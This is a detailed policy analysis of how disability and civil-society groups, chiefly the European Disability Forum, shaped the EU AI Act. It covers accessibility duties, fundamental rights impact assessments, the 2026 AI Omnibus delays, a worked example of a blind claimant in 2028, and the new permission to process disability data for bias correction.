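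Providers would assess this themselves against three criteria. Under the Presidency's proposed safeguards, they would have to document their reasoning, hand it over on request and register the exempted system in a dedicated database. Authorities could carry out random checks and order corrections. These safeguards partly answered the campaigners' objection, since a provider could no longer opt out without leaving a record. Enforcement would still have depended largely on whether authorities had enough staff to carry out the checks.

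Parliament only partly sided with the campaigners on this point. The Presidency reported that Parliament wanted to change the criteria to give providers more flexibility. In Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* (2023), Daniel Leufer of Access Now had already called Parliament's test "something much worse" than the Council's. He also doubted that any system sold for a listed use was purely accessory to the decision. If he was right, an honest provider would rarely need the exemption.

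In DOT Europe's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), industry associations supported the Act's aims but said that some proposed measures would work against them. They asked negotiators to concentrate on high-risk uses and avoid strict requirements for general-purpose systems, as reported in Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). This is a reasonable objection to regulating every model as if it were dangerous, but it directly conflicts with EDF's view that low-risk systems can exclude or endanger disabled people.

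The main concerns about fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) were cost and duplication, and Parliament had made allowances for both. It excused small and medium-sized firms from consulting affected groups because they might lack the resources. EU data protection law already requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, and the two assessments would often have described the same system, the same people and many of the same risks. Parliament therefore let deployers carry them out together and reuse parts of the data protection assessment in the FRIA.

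The overlap is only partial, though. A data protection assessment starts from the use of personal data, so it could easily miss a touchscreen that blind visitors cannot operate. Parliament's FRIA might have missed it too, because its nine required elements did not include accessibility, which the coalition had requested in 2021.

Some compromise proposals would have limited fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) to the public sector. Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, and ENNHRI, the network of national human rights institutions, opposed this in a joint statement. According to the statement, the argument for leaving out private companies was that a proposed law on corporate due diligence would cover them. Equinet and ENNHRI replied that this law would require less information, and that companies were as much a source of discrimination by AI as public bodies were.

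### Who influenced Parliament's text?

EDF says it suggested the accessibility clause, and good circumstantial evidence supports this. The Commission's proposal contained no such duty. EDF had led the coalition's work on accessibility for over a year. It had also asked for a link to the European Accessibility Act, and Parliament put one in the recital. Noori and Uldry also gave a specific account of whom they had persuaded and when, and the dates of the documents are consistent with it.

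But the amendments do not show who proposed the clause to the rapporteurs, and EDF's account comes from its explainer and an interview with its funder. Other organisations had also asked for accessibility, including the more than 70 that signed the April 2023 statement. EDF probably brought about the clause, or at least its timing. The result still fell well short of EDF's demand for binding rules at every level of risk, which may be why EDF did not claim credit in its June statement.

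The coalition's claim about FRIAs is harder to assess. The European AI & Society Fund counted impact assessments among its grantees' "tangible victories" in Parliament, and quoted EDRi as saying that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements". Grantees wrote their reports in April 2023, before either vote, and the fund added the outcomes later. Both had an interest in reporting success, since the grantees hoped for further support and the fund presented the results as evidence of what a fairly small amount of money could do. EDF was not among the grantees whose reports the fund summarised.

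Parliament's FRIA resembles the coalition's 2021 demand. Deployers would have had to identify the people affected and assess the impact on their rights and on the environment. The environmental part is weak evidence of the coalition's influence, even though it is unusual in a rights assessment, because Parliament added environmental duties throughout the Act.

Equinet and ENNHRI wanted much the same things as the coalition: FRIAs for public and private deployers, an objective list of high-risk uses, and complaints by organisations even without an identifiable victim. They spoke for more than 60 public authorities and said they had pressed for strong safeguards since the Commission's proposal. Their joint statement cites an opinion from late October 2023, so it cannot have influenced the votes in May and June. But it shows that the demand had support well beyond the fund's grantees, which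 makes it hard to accept EDRi's claim that nothing would have happened without the coalition. The coalition probably helped to put FRIAs into Parliament's position, but the documents do not show that it was decisive.

Noori and Uldry expected that the harder task would be getting member states to accept the accessibility clause. In its September note, the Presidency listed the articles on complaints and explanations among those ready for political confirmation, but not the article with the accessibility clause or the one on FRIAs.

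## Which demands became law, and what did the 2026 amendment change?

The deal that trilogue negotiators reached in December 2023 kept the accessibility clause. The European Disability Forum (EDF) called the deal a "partial win" because high-risk systems would have to meet accessibility requirements. In EDF's *AI Act agreement*, its president, Yannis Vardakastanis, said that the Act dealt with human rights less comprehensively than EDF had hoped and called on the EU to close the gap "with future initiatives". The next change to the Act, the AI Omnibus of 2026, mainly postponed the gains EDF had made.

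The dates in the last column are for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment or benefits software, unless the table says otherwise.

| Demand | What the coalition asked for | What the Act of 2024 contains | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Requirements for all AI systems | Article 16(l): providers of high-risk systems must meet accessibility requirements. Article 50(5): notices about chatbots and deepfakes must be accessible | Article 16(l) moves to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 50(5) has applied since August 2026 |
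| FRIA | From every deployer of a high-risk system, with affected people involved | Article 27: from public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of AI for credit scoring and for life and health insurance | Moves to December 2027; deployers can reuse parts of a data protection assessment |
| Registration of use | By every deployer of a high-risk system | Articles 49 and 71: by public authorities only; police and migration entries stay secret | No change for deployers, but the duty depends on high-risk rules that start in December 2027 |
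| Notice | To everyone affected by an AI-assisted decision | Article 26(11): to people about whom a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions | Moves to December 2027 |
| Explanation | Of any decision made with AI that the Act covers | Article 86: of decisions with serious effects that rest on a listed high-risk system | Same text; unclear whether people can use it before December 2027 |
| Complaint | By individuals and public interest organisations, with a duty to investigate | Article 85: by any person or organisation, with no right to a ruling | Has applied since August 2026; the EU's AI Office now supervises some providers |
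| Collective redress | Representation for anyone affected | Article 110: collective actions for consumers | Applies from 27 July 2026, six days earlier than planned |

EDF did not get the bans it wanted on AI that decides access to jobs, education and benefits. The Act treats these systems as high-risk, so companies can sell them if they follow the rules.

### The accessibility clause

Parliament's 2023 text mentioned the European Accessibility Act only in a recital. Article 16(l) of the final Act cites it in a binding clause, along with the 2016 directive on public bodies' websites and apps. The law firm Hogan Lovells tells companies in *EU AI Act* that this is "not simply a cross-reference".

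The clause requires accessibility "in accordance with" the two directives. The better reading is that high-risk systems must meet the directives' requirements whether or not the 2019 law lists them, because otherwise the clause would only repeat duties that companies already have. But a provider could still argue from this wording that recruitment software, which is not listed, is exempt.

Article 16(l) binds providers but not deployers. A benefits office that runs accessible software on an inaccessible touchscreen would therefore not breach it. The office might also overlook the problem in its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), because Article 27 does not list accessibility as something to assess. For systems below the high-risk level, accessibility is still left to voluntary codes, except in the notices required by Article 50.

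### What the coalition thought of the final text

On 3 April 2024 the coalition published a joint assessment, Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). EDF helped to produce it, since EDF's Kave Noori is one of the eleven contributors named in the document. The document has no list of signatories.

The contributors doubted that the FRIA would prevent violations of rights. Article 27 requires deployers to list the risks of harm and say what they will do if the harm occurs, but not to judge whether those risks are acceptable or prevent them where possible. Parliament's version would have barred deployers from using a system without a plan to reduce the risks. The criticism is right about Article 27 but leaves out Article 26, which requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses an unacceptable risk to people's rights.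 An honest FRIA could give them that reason, but a deployer that plays down the risks in its own assessment would probably keep using the system.

Negotiators also removed the duty to involve affected people. A recital says only that deployers, such as a benefits office, "could" involve them. Involvement matters more for disabled people than for most groups, because officials who have never used a screen reader are unlikely to foresee everything that can go wrong with one.

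Police and migration authorities must carry out FRIAs too, but the public will not see even a summary, or learn that an authority uses a particular system. The contributors thought the risks to human rights were arguably greatest in these areas. Some secrecy is reasonable in police work, since a suspect could exploit details of how a system operates, but it is harder to justify hiding the fact that an asylum office uses AI at all.

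Public interest organisations seem able to complain to national authorities under the Act, although Amnesty International and its partners objected that they could not. Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, allows complaints from "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach, and an organisation such as EDF is a legal person. Amnesty and its partners were right that the Act gives individuals no right to have an organisation represent them. The Act also lacks the right to take the national authority to court, which was in Parliament's version.

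### From implementation to the Omnibus

After the 2023 deal, EDF promised its members materials on putting the Act into practice. It produced a guide to monitoring implementation in each country, which it updated in October 2025. National work can make a difference because governments choose the authorities that handle complaints. Governments can also go beyond the Act in some areas. For example, Article 2(11) lets them adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does, according to the amended text published as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

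The month after EDF updated its guide, the Commission proposed to change the AI Act. Before the proposal came out, EDF was one of 127 organisations that asked the Commission, in Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, to halt any attempt to reopen the Act or EU data protection law. They also warned that providers would be able to exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules without anyone knowing.

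The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply.

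Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and toys, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The part of the Act that lawmakers postponed includes the duties on accessibility, notices and FRIAs. The *Article 16* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the new dates for accessibility.

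Lawmakers gave their reasons in the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what compliance involved, at a higher cost than lawmakers had expected. The Commission had wanted the countdown to the rules applying to begin only once it had confirmed that standards were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this and set fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

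This is a fair argument for postponing rules on matters such as accuracy or cybersecurity, where providers need to know what to measure, but it is weaker for the duties EDF cared about most. Europe already has a technical standard for accessible digital products, and the European Accessibility Act already applies. An employer can tell applicants that it uses AI without a technical standard. FRIAs are a harder case, because deployers need information from providers, whose duties have been postponed.

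In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act still overregulates, asking too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU only gave itself more time. This is largely correct for the high-risk rules, most of which will eventually apply much as lawmakers wrote them in 2024. Whether they are excessive depends on the duty. Telling a jobseeker about an algorithm costs little, while documenting and testing a complex system may cost a small company a great deal.

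One proposal, supported by Parliament, would have gone beyond delay by taking AI in regulated products out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules and leaving it to the laws on each product. On 8 April 2026 EDF signed a letter against this, HOPE's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), with 31 other organisations, including BEUC, European doctors and hospitals, and testing bodies such as the German TÜV association. The signatories argued that lawmakers would have to amend about twelve other laws to put the AI requirements back. The testing bodies also had a commercial interest, since companies pay them to check products.

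The letter does not mention accessibility, but Article 16(l), the accessibility duty for high-risk AI, was at stake too. Only machinery moved out, and the Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery law. The Omnibus lists the AI Act articles that the Commission must carry over, and Article 16 is not among them, so the accessibility duty appears no longer to apply to high-risk AI in machines. Medical devices and toys stayed in. The Commission can relax some duties for them where other laws protect people equally well, but not the duty in Article 16.

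### A refusal in 2028

Suppose a blind woman claims a disability benefit in 2028. The office refuses her claim after scoring it with high-risk software that has just come onto the market. She then applies for a job, and a private recruiter turns her down after ranking the applicants with equally new software.

Before first using its software, the office must carry out an FRIA. It has to describe how and how often it will use the software, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how staff will oversee the software and what happens if something goes wrong. It sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which checks that AI systems comply with the Act. It also registers its use of the software in the EU database, with a summary of the FRIA that the woman can read.

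The recruiter does not have to do any of this. Article 27 covers private companies that provide public services. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples, but not ordinary recruitment. Data protection law will usually require the recruiter to assess its software, but not to publish the assessment. The database will show that the software exists, but not that this recruiter uses it.

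Both must tell her that they are using a high-risk system. The Act does not require the notice to name the product or link to its database entry, both of which the coalition wanted in 2021. If she considers that the decision harmed her rights, she can ask either of them to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful", but the article does not require a format she can read. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. For her, that would mean at least a document that works with her screen reader.

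She can complain about both refusals to the market surveillance authority, and so can a disability organisation. If a company built the recruitment software on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office in Brussels supervises that company, while the national authority still supervises the recruiter. Neither authority can award her the benefit or the job. For that she would need to appeal under national benefits law or bring a discrimination case against the recruiter, in which the explanation could be useful evidence. As a claimant and jobseeker, she cannot join a consumer action over either refusal.

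All this assumes new software. The Omnibus also moved the cut-off date for older systems:

| When the software first went on sale | Benefits office | Private recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 December 2027 | Rules apply | Rules apply |
| Earlier, but with significant design changes since that date | Rules apply | Rules apply |
| Earlier, with no such changes | Must comply by 2 August 2030 | No deadline |

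A provider can sell new copies of an older system after the cut-off, as long as the design stays the same. The recruiter could therefore avoid the high-risk rules for years by choosing a product from 2027. Frequent software updates should limit this, but small updates may not count as significant.

If the woman had received her refusals in December 2026, she would have had much less legal protection. The rules on notices and FRIAs would not yet have applied. She could have asked for an explanation under Article 86, which was not postponed. But the office could have replied that no system was legally high-risk until the classification rules took effect, and the Omnibus does not settle who would be right.

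### EDF's objections

EDF set out its case in June 2026 in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes*, and summarised it in *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities*. One of its objections was that delaying the promised safeguards would let AI go on shaping decisions about jobs and benefits without them.

**Equality bodies.** Under the 2024 Act, public bodies that fight discrimination could request documents directly from providers and deployers. The 2026 amendment makes them go through the market surveillance authority. EDF fears that an overstretched authority with little knowledge of discrimination will delay or filter requests. The amendment does require the authority to act without undue delay, and it leaves equality bodies any powers they have under other laws. How much they lose will therefore vary by country, and those with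 weak national powers will depend on the authority having enough staff.

Before the 2026 amendment, organisations had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to support staff in learning about it. To illustrate the risk, EDF gives the example of an official who trusts the software too much when deciding on disability benefits. For high-risk systems, Article 26 will still require deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained people, so EDF's example is mainly a problem until that rule applies.

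Providers who decide that a listed system is not high-risk must still register it, a safeguard that EDF was pleased to see was kept in the negotiations. But they no longer have to name the countries where they sell the system or summarise their grounds for exempting it, an explanation the coalition had counted on in 2024. Authorities can still ask for the provider's full reasoning, but disability organisations will see only which exemption the provider used.

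The Omnibus adds bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. EDF supported the bans but thought such an important change needed more deliberation than a simplification law allowed.

### Disability data without consent

EDF's most difficult objection concerns health and disability data. The 2024 Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, without asking the people concerned. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI. They may use the data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must also protect it, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias.

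An example shows why lawmakers wanted this. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for jobs through one system and 200 get interviews. Fifty of the applicants are disabled, and only two of them (4 percent) get interviews, compared with about 21 percent of the others. An employer who does not know which applicants are disabled sees only the overall rate of 20 percent. Deleting disability from the data would not help if the system gives people lower scores for gaps in their CVs.

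EDF itself complained in 2021 that discrimination is hard to prove without results for many candidates. Asking candidates for consent would not fully solve the problem, because people who fear discrimination may be the least willing to disclose a disability, which could make the sample misleading. A jobseeker who needs the employer's goodwill is also hardly free to refuse.

But those same fears are a good reason to respect a refusal. An applicant may have deliberately hidden a disability from the employer, who would then have to get the information elsewhere or guess it from the CV to test for bias. EDF also points out that organisations would largely judge for themselves when they need the data and whether they have kept within the limits. The ban on sharing protects privacy, but it also seems to keep out independent auditors who might check their compliance. EDF also worries that companies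 will profit from recordings of signing or unusual speech without paying the people who made them. Article 4a does not allow general product development, but correcting bias in a speech recogniser can be hard to distinguish from improving it.

More data may also achieve less than lawmakers hope. If only three of the fifty disabled applicants are blind, an employer can learn almost nothing from their results about how the system treats blind people. The employer could learn more by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ in only one detail, such as a career gap, or by paying disabled volunteers to try the system. These methods would miss some of the bias that appears in real use, so they cannot entirely replace real data.

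There is a reasonable case for letting a benefits office or large employer use disability data to check a high-risk system for bias, provided that someone independent oversees the work. The case is much weaker for other kinds of AI. EDF's strongest argument is that lawmakers should have imposed stronger duties instead of making sensitive data easier to use. The permission to use this data has applied since July 2026, but providers of high-risk systems do not have to examine their data for bias until December 2027. Article 4a expressly creates no obligation for anyone else to look for bias.
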